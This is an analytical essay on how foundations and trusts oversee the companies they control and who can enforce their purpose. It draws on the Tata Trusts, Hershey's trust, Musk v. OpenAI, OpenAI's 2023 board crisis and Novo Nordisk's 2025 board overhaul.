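Each side has raised concerns about the other's interests. Business Today's *Noel Tata led welfare trust gets nod to invest Rs 150 crore* reports that Noel Tata and two of his children hold three of the five seats at one of the smaller trusts. According to Asianet News' Kannada report *ಟಾಟಾ ಗ್ರೂಪ್ ವಿವಾದ*, Jimmy Tata, who is Ratan Tata's brother and also a trustee, compared putting one family on so many trust boards to a backdoor takeover of Tata Sons. But Jimmy Tata himself owns about 0.8% of Tata Sons and wants the company to go public.

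Noel Tata has asked about dealings between TVS Motor, where Srinivasan is chairman emeritus, and a warehousing company whose directors, according to his letter, include Chandrasekaran's wife and son. Tata Sons said nobody was required to tell it about the dealings. Its independent directors found that the interests had not been disclosed but that this broke no conflict-of-interest rule, according to NDTV Profit's *Noel Tata Flags Chandrasekaran's Presence In Room During Reappointment Vote* (2026).

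None of this shows that either side captured the trusts. Both make a plausible case about what is good for the charities. Noel Tata fears pressure from short-term investors, while his opponents point to the central bank's orders and question whether charities should fight to keep control of a company. But even without capture, division weakened the trusts. They own two-thirds of Tata Sons, yet they could not win a vote on its board because their two representatives were split and the chairman whose job was in dispute had the casting vote.

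### When managers capture the board

Politicians and families who fight over a company leave behind votes, letters and lawsuits. Managers who have captured a controlling body leave much less evidence, because they usually need the body only to not interfere. A board that has examined the managers' plans and found nothing wrong also doesn't interfere, so an outside observer has to rely on indirect signs to tell whether a board has been captured.

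Overlapping membership is the easiest sign of capture to check. Directors who sit on both boards, as most of OpenAI's foundation directors do, may have to judge decisions they helped to make. But some overlap can be useful. Hansmann and Thomsen found the highest profits where a few foundation directors also had roles in the company. It is a worse sign if the controlling body has no staff or budget of its own. If the Tarn Foundation employs nobody who can read a laboratory report, it has to accept Reece's summary.

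Business and family ties deserve scrutiny, but they do not reliably predict how people will vote. Noel Tata's wife is the sister of Shapoor Mistry, whose family group is the largest minority shareholder in Tata Sons and wants the company to list, according to Business Today's *Who controls Tata Sons?*. Noel Tata is nevertheless the leading opponent of a listing.

A board's failure to refuse any proposals is weak evidence of capture after a few proposals and stronger evidence after many. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Reece has captured the foundation's board. A captured board never refuses him, while an independent one refuses one major proposal in 20. If the board approves ten major proposals in a row, the chance of capture rises only to about 29%, because an independent board would do the same about 60% of the time. After 60 approvals in a row, it rises to about 84%, because an independent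 board would do that less than 5% of the time.

But the calculation assumes that Reece brings every idea to the board. If he knows the board will reject a bad proposal, he may never make one, and a strong board will then have no refusals either. A more useful record would include the proposals he withdrew or changed after the board asked questions. Without such a record, it is hard for anyone to tell whether a controlling body has done its job.

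### What the usual remedies would have missed

The usual remedies are term limits, appointment by outsiders, and rules on pay and conflicts of interest. After the disaster in Siena, Italy's banking foundations agreed with the finance ministry in 2015 to limit members' terms, review their pay and require relevant experience. They also agreed to a one-year gap between a post at a foundation and one in politics or at its bank, according to a 2020 IMF review of the agreement.

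Term limits stop one person from dominating a body for decades, and they might have left the Tata Trusts less dependent on Ratan Tata. They would have changed little in Siena, where the same parties would have chosen the replacements. In Andalusia, Unicaja kept one chairman from 1991 and had few bad loans, while CajaSur had three chairmen from 1997 and many bad loans. If colleagues can renew a member's term, they may also use that power against the member, as happened to Mehli Mistry. A single long term avoids that problem, but its holder may rely on managers while learning the business.

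Outside appointment is a good defence against managers choosing their own overseers, but it was also how politicians gained control in Siena, where outsiders named the entire governing body. Dividing the appointments among several groups helps only if those groups want different things. Siena's parties were rivals, but they could all benefit from keeping the bank in local hands. The cajas also reserved seats for different groups, and politicians occupied many of them anyway. Nav Canada's ban on politicians would have kept them out, though perhaps not people who were merely loyal to a party.

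Limits on pay would not have addressed the main problem in any of these cases. Siena's politicians wanted influence over a bank and its grants, and the Tata trustees are fighting over who runs a conglomerate. Low pay may make things worse by discouraging people with expertise from serving. Unicaja paid its board members an average of €231,000, compared with €90,000 at CajaSur. A comparison of two banks cannot prove the point, but Cuñat and Garicano argue that a good salary for a qualified chairman costs less than the losses an unqualified one can cause.

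Conflict-of-interest rules cover interests that people can declare, such as a contract, a shareholding or a job. The 2015 agreement would have delayed Giuseppe Mussari, a lawyer with no financial background, in moving from chair of the Siena foundation to chair of the bank. It would not have covered party loyalty or affection for a local institution. The rules' effect also depends on who applies them. At Tata Sons, the directors who cleared their colleagues of a conflict had to go on working with them.

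Rules on competence fit the evidence from the cajas better than any of these. LSE's *Addressing significant hidden factor behind Spain's failed banks* reports that a senior official said the findings had contributed to Spain's efforts to make the cajas' boards more professional and independent. But an expert can serve the wrong people, and competence rules would not have resolved the dispute at the Tata Trusts, which has experienced executives and lawyers on both sides.

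In another part of the 2015 agreement, foundations promised to put no more than 33% of their assets into any one company. This was the measure most likely to have saved Siena's fortune, but an industrial foundation that exists to control one large company could rarely accept such a limit without giving up control. Moreover, nobody in Italy could force a foundation to comply. The 1998 law had failed to make Siena's foundation give up its bank, and a 2003 court ruling had weakened the finance ministry's power to supervise foundations. The IMF warned that the ministry still could not enforce the agreement.

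## Who can hold the controlling body to its purpose

Suppose three members of the Tarn Foundation's board approve Reece's cheaper reagent because they want paid seats on Tarn's own board. They have broken the charter, but the breach has no consequences unless somebody takes them to court. That person needs standing, the right to bring that particular complaint. In an ordinary company, shareholders have standing and a financial reason to use it. A foundation has no shareholders, and the households that drink the water are members of the public, who usually cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose.

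### Officials, courts and named enforcers

A private trust must have a beneficiary whom a court can identify, such as the founder's daughter, so that she can sue if the trustees cheat her. A charity serves a purpose instead, so American states traditionally leave enforcement to the attorney general, who can sue a charity's board and in many states can also investigate it. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, describe this supervision as weak in practice. Attorneys general are usually elected, and supervising charities wins few votes. Most assign few or no lawyers to charities, and they tend to act in response to scandals rather than annual reports.

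An attorney general supervises the charity, not the company it owns. In 1980 New York's highest court stopped the state's attorney general from suing companies for unpaid dividends on shares that charities held, because the charities could bring that claim themselves. On that reasoning, an attorney general could sue the Tarn Foundation's board for letting Reece ship bad kits but could not use charity law to sue Reece itself.

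It can also be unclear which state supervises a charity. OpenAI's foundation answers to the attorneys general of both Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. A California appeals court held in 1978 that California law governed the running of a charity whose founders, assets and work were mostly in the state, although they had incorporated it elsewhere. The Bishop Estate, a rich Hawaiian school charity, considered moving its legal home, possibly to a Sioux reservation in South Dakota, to escape Hawaii's supervision. It hesitated because, as a trust, it needed a court's approval to move.

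By 2008, almost half of US states, including California and New York, allowed donors to enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general, according to Klick and Sitkoff. A few also let other individuals sue when the attorney general chose not to.

In Denmark, a permanent agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises industrial foundations. It can remove a foundation's directors, and a board needs its consent to change the charter. It sees every foundation's accounts each year, so it can act without waiting for a scandal. But it checks whether a board has obeyed the law and the charter, and leaves business judgment to the board. If a charter requires only the company's sound development, as the Hempel Foundation's does, the agency has little basis for objecting to a profitable product that harms the public.

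Courts have the strongest powers but generally wait for someone to bring a case. They can also refuse a board's request to change its purpose. In 1999 the trustees behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania had $608 million in accumulated income and wanted to spend $25 million a year on training teachers of disadvantaged children. They relied on cy pres, a doctrine under which a court can redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one no longer works. The judge refused because the founders had wanted the school to care for as many children as its income allowed.

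A purpose trust that is not a charity falls outside the attorney general's usual duties. Its founder can name an enforcer in the trust agreement, and a court can usually appoint one if the founder has not. Anthropic's agreement gives this role to the company and to shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A founder who names the enforcer can pick someone who understands the business, but can also avoid enforcement by picking someone who will never sue.

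### What shareholders of a public benefit corporation can do

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting their duty to balance profit with other interests. Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

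In Tarn, two of the 100 shares would be enough. In a very large private company, the rule excludes almost everyone. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of a trial in May 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, so 2% would have cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) set the threshold only for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The legislature has since closed that possible gap by extending the threshold to every type of action to enforce the balancing duty.

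The people meant to benefit from the company's purpose have no such right, and they may not learn what the directors have done. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its certificate or bylaws require publication.

Those who can sue have little reason to. Suppose Tarn is a PBC and an investor with two shares wants to stop the cheaper reagent, which would add $2 million a year to profits. If she wins, she gives up her $40,000 share of that profit each year, on top of her legal fees. To win, she has to overcome the wide discretion the law gives PBC directors. Even if she succeeds, the company's certificate can protect directors who had no conflict of interest from paying damages.

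This right also works only against the company's directors. The Tarn Foundation, with 60 shares, could use it against them, but nobody could use it against the foundation's board. Other law restrains a controlling shareholder that takes more than its share of the company's money, but this protects investors and does not help keep the water tests accurate.

### Hershey's abandoned sale

A charity has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey for more than a century. Its founder, Milton Hershey, built a town around his factory and in 1918 gave the company to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children. By 2002 the trust held 31% of the shares and 77% of the votes, and more than half of its wealth was in the company. Officials in the Pennsylvania attorney general's office urged the trustees to diversify. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the controlling stake.

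Residents feared for the factory and organized a campaign called Derail the Sale. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, and both he and his opponent came out against the sale. Fisher asked the local court to stop it, and on September 4 the judge barred the trustees from agreeing to any sale while the case continued. Cetient's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* reproduces the order, which covered "any or all of the shares" the trust held in the company.

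The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. The best came from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, which offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On September 17, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. An appeals court upheld the judge's order the next day.

#### What the share price showed

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the trust's control was costing.

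| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | None yet | $62.50 |
| July 25 | The Wall Street Journal reports the planned sale | $78.30 |
| September 4 | The judge blocks the sale for the time being | $72.51 |
| September 17 | The trustees are still meeting when trading ends | $73.81 |
| September 18 | Investors learn that the sale is off | $65.00 |

They used an event study, which estimates how far a share would have moved with the rest of the market on a given day and attributes the remainder to the news. They estimated that the announcement raised Hershey's share price by 25.5% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. To check that these were not ordinary swings, they compared them with the share's movements on 600 randomly chosen trading days. Both were clearly outside the normal range, but the drop on the day of the judge's order was not statistically significant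 by the usual standard.

They reasoned that if the trustees had been using their votes well, the prospect of a new owner would not have raised the share price so much. In their reading, the official responsible for protecting the charity destroyed $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth by blocking the sale. About $850 million of this belonged to the trust, which also had to keep bearing the risk of owning so much of one company.

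Klick and Sitkoff's dollar figures are too high because they applied the 25.5% to Hershey's market value after the jump instead of before it. Using the earlier value, the total is about $2.2 billion and the trust's share is about $675 million, still a large sum for a school with fewer than 2,000 pupils.

The cause of the jump is less clear. Investors may have expected better management, or they may have expected a buyer to overpay. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust gave up the money in either case. That supports their claim about the charity's loss but not their larger claim about a loss to society, because if Wrigley had paid too much, Hershey's shareholders would have gained at the expense of Wrigley's. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that one company's share price over a few weeks can't show how charitable trusts perform in general.

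#### Whether the purpose included the town

Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not use a trust in ways that injure the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its stated purpose, and that the trust deed named only the school. The deed gave them full power over investments and did not tell them to keep the company. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* sides with the trustees and argues that Fisher and the courts inverted basic trust law.

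The judge thought that the school, company and community depended on one another and that a buyer would probably cut jobs. *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* (Kurie, 2025) gives the best case for taking the town seriously. Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up there, describes how workers, residents and former pupils had come to rely on the arrangement over several generations. Many of them thought that a small, insular group of trustees was serving its own interests.

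The trustees still had the better reading of the deed. If a founder's unwritten hopes for a town can override the purpose he wrote down, an attorney general can find almost any local interest in a charter. But the judge's other reason is harder to dismiss. The trust's income had always exceeded the school's needs, and the trustees already had hundreds of millions of dollars they could not spend. Another $675 million might have done little for children unless the school admitted many more of them. Keeping control did not guarantee local jobs either, since Hershey announced layoffs in 2007.

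Pennsylvania's legislature soon changed the law to take the town's interests into account. Since November 2002, if a charity controls a listed company donated by the company's founder, its trustees have had to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees need clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, for example to avoid damage to the charity's purpose. The trust still had roughly 80% of the votes in 2025, according to Kurie.

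#### An enforcer who is absent or has other aims

Fisher's office had privately pressed the trustees to diversify, then sued them when they tried to do it by selling control. He said he had never meant for them to sell the company. That may be true, but he was also running for office, and his television advertisements claimed he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. Ten trustees left the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale, and four people from central Pennsylvania joined it.

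In less dramatic years, the state responded more slowly and mildly to the trustees' conduct. Former pupils had complained for years about conflicts of interest and how the trustees ran the school. Fisher reached an agreement with the trustees on conflicts and admissions in 2002 and revised it in 2003. His successors reached further settlements in 2013 and 2016 over trustees' pay and conflicts of interest. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, calls the reforms marginal because they left the trust with far more money than its purpose required. The need for repeated settlements suggests that the earlier ones had not worked well.

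The former pupils knew the school and cared about it, but they could not sue its trustees. A lower court had ruled that their association could sue, partly because of the trust's size and importance, according to FindLaw. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2006. It called their concern commendable but ruled that the trust's terms had not made them a "shadow board" with standing to challenge the trustees.

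Attorneys general sometimes act against managers who have too much influence over a charity. In New York, seven charitable funds held nonvoting stock in Reader's Digest on behalf of the Metropolitan Museum, Lincoln Center and other institutions. Company executives dominated the funds' boards while the share price plunged and dividends shrank. In 2001 the state's attorney general persuaded the funds to dissolve and hand their holdings, worth $1.7 billion, to the institutions, which could then sell the shares. Some institutions had earlier complained about the restrictions, but they said little during the negotiations, when they had reason not to offend either side.

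### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a private donor could hold the nonprofit to its purpose when an attorney general had not. Musk helped found the nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he started a rival company, xAI. He sued in March 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he refiled the case in federal court a few months later.

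Musk alleged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission and profited from doing so. The jury heard two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). In a further claim, Musk accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, of aiding the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

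OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given the money through an intermediary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 and let the case go to trial, so Musk, as a donor, got much further than Hershey's former pupils had.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on their verdict form. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said substantial evidence supported the finding.

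Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment. Because he filed in federal court in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to it in its early years should have known sooner.

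No one ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The jury also did not consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would have difficulty there.

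Time limits on lawsuits work badly when an organization's purpose changes slowly, because it is harder to say when the wrong happened than it usually is with a broken contract. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured it in October 2025, with several large investments in between. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit was still in full control. By 2024 it was too late to sue over the early steps, and the restructuring that Musk most wanted to reverse had not yet happened.

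Musk's motives were mixed at best. He owned a competing company, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk could still have been right about the charity, but a rival who wins such a case may ask for whatever hurts the company most, even if another remedy would serve the charity's purpose better. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had chosen to negotiate, and reached agreements with OpenAI in 2025. The lawsuit did make insiders testify under oath about matters the public rarely hears about, including the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and the work of OpenAI's safety committee.

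### How the enforcers compare

An enforcer has to find out what the controlling body is doing, pay for a case, want to bring it to protect the purpose, and be able to win a useful remedy.

| Enforcer | Information | Resources | Motive | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Charities' reports and power to investigate | Few charity lawyers in most states | Public attention and local politics | Court orders, new trustees, negotiated terms |
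| Danish Business Authority | Audited accounts every year | Permanent staff | Official duty | Removal of directors, refusal of charter changes |
| Court | Mostly what the parties present | Depends on others to bring and fund the case | No stake of its own | Binding orders |
| Named enforcer of a purpose trust | Whatever the trust agreement provides | Whatever the trust agreement provides | Depends on who it is | Orders to follow the trust's terms |
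| Shareholders of a PBC | A report at least every two years | Their own money | Usually profit | Review of the directors' decisions, rarely damages |
| Donor | Little until a lawsuit begins | The donor's own money | Personal, sometimes competitive | Court orders, if the donor sues in time |

Musk had enough money and Fisher easily got a remedy, but motive is the most common weakness in the table and the hardest to fix by law. A bigger budget would let an attorney general read more annual reports, but it would not change what wins elections, as Klick and Sitkoff point out.

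Public pressure can change that, for better or worse. Kurie argues that Pennsylvania acted in 2002 only because workers, residents and journalists protested, and he sees a similar role for EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than sixty Californian foundations, unions and nonprofits. The coalition cannot compel OpenAI to do anything, but it can make it harder for an attorney general to ignore the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to watch it closely. Pressure works best when the people who care are numerous and live in one place, as they did in Hershey. It is less likely to help when the harm is technical or spread thinly across the world.

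Founders have more freedom than legislators to choose an enforcer with a suitable motive. If Holm used a purpose trust, she could name an association of water utilities as its enforcer, entitle it to Tarn's laboratory results and set aside money for its lawyers. The association could identify a bad test. But its members also buy the kits, and some of them might accept a worse test at a lower price.

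## When a controlling body uses its power

Suppose the Tarn Foundation's board does its job, so nobody has to sue. It learns that Reece misled it about the cheaper reagent and replaces three of Tarn's directors, and on a Friday the new majority dismisses him. Every step is lawful. On Monday Tarn's chemists announce that they will follow Reece to a rival that has promised them all jobs. The foundation's board now has to choose between taking Reece back and owning a laboratory without chemists.

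The foundation has the formal power to dismiss Reece, meaning that the law and the charter allow it. Its usable power covers only the decisions it could sustain once employees, investors, lenders and customers responded. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in November 2023, but it could not sustain the decision and took him back five days later. In the autumn of 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation succeeded in forcing out seven of Novo Nordisk's 12 directors over the objections of several large investors.

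### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a controlling body can have. The nonprofit controlled a "capped-profit" company, which limited the returns investors and employees could earn. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report on the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit.

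Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified for the trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure and believed it could resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Two, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran the company. The other four, who were enough for a majority, were McCauley, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

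#### Why the directors acted

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document with evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner said there was no single cause for Altman's removal. In testimony reported in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

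Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for one of Elon Musk's companies, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

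Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board. When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

#### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They said in a public statement that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

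The board made Murati interim chief executive. She had her own complaints about Altman, but she wanted him to stay in the job and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She feared that researchers would leave for Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and she kept in close touch with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

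On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which OpenAI's employees could join. Nadella testified that he made the offer to prevent OpenAI from imploding, which would have endangered Microsoft's investment (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

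On Monday employees published a letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not known at first about Microsoft's plan.

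The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The letter doesn't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many to save the sale, and how many for fear of being left behind if their colleagues quit.

Sutskever confirmed that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but no merger followed. By Wednesday, November 22, they had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair along with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

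Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which by the lawyer's account included the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of a new one. Altman's own lawyer then elicited a different account, in which the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That account is legally correct, and no court, regulator or shareholder overruled the directors. Altman had said more bluntly on a 2024 podcast that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure.

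The attempt may have weakened the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors seemed to lack the safety experience of those who had left. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and she resigned.

### Novo Nordisk in the autumn of 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation started by pushing for the early exit of Novo Nordisk's chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May 2025, after the American drug maker Eli Lilly had taken market share from the company's obesity drug, Wegovy. His successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced 9,000 job cuts the next month. By late October the company's shares had fallen more than 40% that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk chair, board members to quit after dispute with top shareholder* (2025).

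The foundation then criticized the directors for recognizing changes in the American market too slowly and for being too cautious about replacing managers. The board offered to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its members, but the foundation wanted more extensive change. On October 21 the board gave in. Novo Nordisk (2025) said that it had taken into account the foundation's majority of the votes and would call a shareholders' meeting. Chair Helge Lund and six independent directors would not stand for election.

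The same day, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) named its candidates. It wanted its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to also chair the company for two or three years, help Doustdar carry out his plans and find a longer-term chair. Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. The foundation argued that the business was changing too fast to wait for the annual meeting in March.

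#### The arithmetic of the vote

Electing a director takes a simple majority. The count below starts from Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights per 21 October 2025* (2025) and leaves out shares the company holds, which cannot vote. Figures for the smaller holdings are estimates.

| Holder | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, through its A shares | 107.5 billion | 76.1% |
| Foundation, through its B shares | 1.8 billion | 1.3% |
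| Norway's sovereign wealth fund | 0.8 billion | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 31.1 billion | 22.0% |

The Norwegian fund was the third-largest shareholder. Its stake of 1.79% of the capital was worth $5.54 billion in June, but it held only B shares. Even if every outside investor had voted against it, the foundation would have won by more than three to one.

Several investors objected anyway. The Norwegian fund abstained on all five proposals, and the California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk stock falls premarket as investors brace for contentious vote* reported that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended abstaining because it saw "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders". Union Investment,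 a German fund manager, supported the new board but warned against "bold actions or risky deals". Sørensen and Doustdar had just failed to stop a rival from buying Metsera, an obesity drug developer.

On November 14 shareholders elected Sørensen and three others. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) reported in *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* that, for the first time, one person would chair both the foundation and the company. A fifth candidate had withdrawn shortly before the meeting, and the foundation left his seat open until March.

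#### What followed

After the meeting, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. That leaves small investors in a weak position, and the foundation too if Sørensen makes a mistake, because he would be judging his own work. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen report that the head of the Danish Shareholders' Association called for an independent chair within 18 months. Sørensen told investors that the foundation did not want to be so closely involved in the long run. By the spring of 2026, five of the eight shareholder-elected directors were independent, but Sørensen was still chair.

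The foundation clearly got the board it wanted, but the company's results since then have been mixed, and it is still hard to tell whether the change was right. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose 4% at constant exchange rates and operating profit rose 27% before write-downs and other adjustments, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*. Net profit fell 16%, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). For the whole year, the company expects adjusted sales to be between 2% lower and 2% higher. A pill version of Wegovy brought in about 7% of the quarter's sales, but the company was already preparing it before the new directors arrived.

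### Why one decision held and the other did not

Nobody could outvote either controlling body. Novo Nordisk's unhappy investors had too few votes and no other way to put pressure on the directors. Altman's supporters among the investors and staff had no votes, but they could bypass the board by taking most of OpenAI's value elsewhere. Microsoft could have absorbed OpenAI's 770 employees into one division, and it already had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology. Novo Nordisk had about 78,500 employees in 80 countries, and if a few hundred had left, the company would still have had its factories, patents and drug approvals.

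Microsoft's offer had a large effect although OpenAI's staff never had to accept it. Suppose the Tarn Foundation's board values Tarn at 100 under a new chief executive, 60 under Reece and 10 if the chemists leave. If the chance that they leave is *p*, refusing to reinstate Reece has an expected value of 100 − 90*p*. Refusing is therefore better than reinstating Reece only if *p* is below about 44%. A rival that promises every chemist a job can raise *p* above that level without hiring anyone.

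Having a successor ready also helped. The Novo Nordisk Foundation named a chair who had run the company for 16 years, and Doustdar ran the daily business throughout. OpenAI's directors had to appoint two interim chief executives in three days, and the first of them wanted Altman back. When Tata Sons removed Cyrus Mistry in 2016, Ratan Tata was available to return at once, and the removal stood after years of litigation.

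Novo Nordisk did not need to raise money that week. Its shares fell 1.5% on the day of the announcement and about 3% early the next morning, but the sales took no cash out of the company because other investors paid for the shares. OpenAI, by contrast, was losing money and relied on Microsoft's computers. Its staff were also waiting for the share sale, while Novo Nordisk estimated in early 2024 that its directors and employees together owned less than 1% of the company.

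The foundation also gave reasons that outsiders could assess. An investor who disagreed that the old board had been slow in America could look at the sales figures. OpenAI's employees were given only one phrase about candor and received many phone calls from people who disputed it.

These differences explain a good deal, but the two cases differ in other ways too. The foundation replaced directors, and few employees would have left the company to follow them. Jørgensen's departure in May is more like Altman's, but he left after profit warnings and a falling share price, while Altman was running the most talked-about company in the industry. More importantly, the foundation and the other investors all wanted to sell more drugs. They disagreed about who should do it and how much say small shareholders should have. OpenAI's directors acted against a chief executive whose success was making investors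 and staff rich. The Novo Nordisk case therefore shows that a foundation with enough votes can force a change meant to improve profits. A foundation's purpose matters most when a change would cost everyone else money, and the case provides little evidence that a foundation could force such a change.

### Poor execution or a weak structure

Perhaps OpenAI's directors had enough power and used it badly. They had months of complaints and a long document, but published only one vague phrase to explain the dismissal. Microsoft learned of it just before the public did. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, found in 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority but had not expected to destabilize the company. On this view, the board could have won if it had chosen a permanent successor, shown employees some of the evidence and spoken to Nadella beforehand.

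The best evidence against this view comes from the two insiders who knew the most. Murati had seen Altman's conduct herself, Sutskever had written it down, and by the end neither wanted him gone. If the full story would have persuaded the staff, one might expect it to have persuaded these two. But Sutskever changed sides when the company already seemed about to collapse, and fear of a collapse strongly influenced Murati too. Their conduct shows that good reasons were no longer enough by then, but we can't infer from it how employees would have reacted if they had read the 52 pages on Friday afternoon.

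Preparing better would also have been harder than it sounds. Altman and Brockman sat on the board, and any employee, investor or possible successor whom the other directors consulted might have warned the two men. A board that must hide its plans from the chief executive will struggle to line up his replacement.

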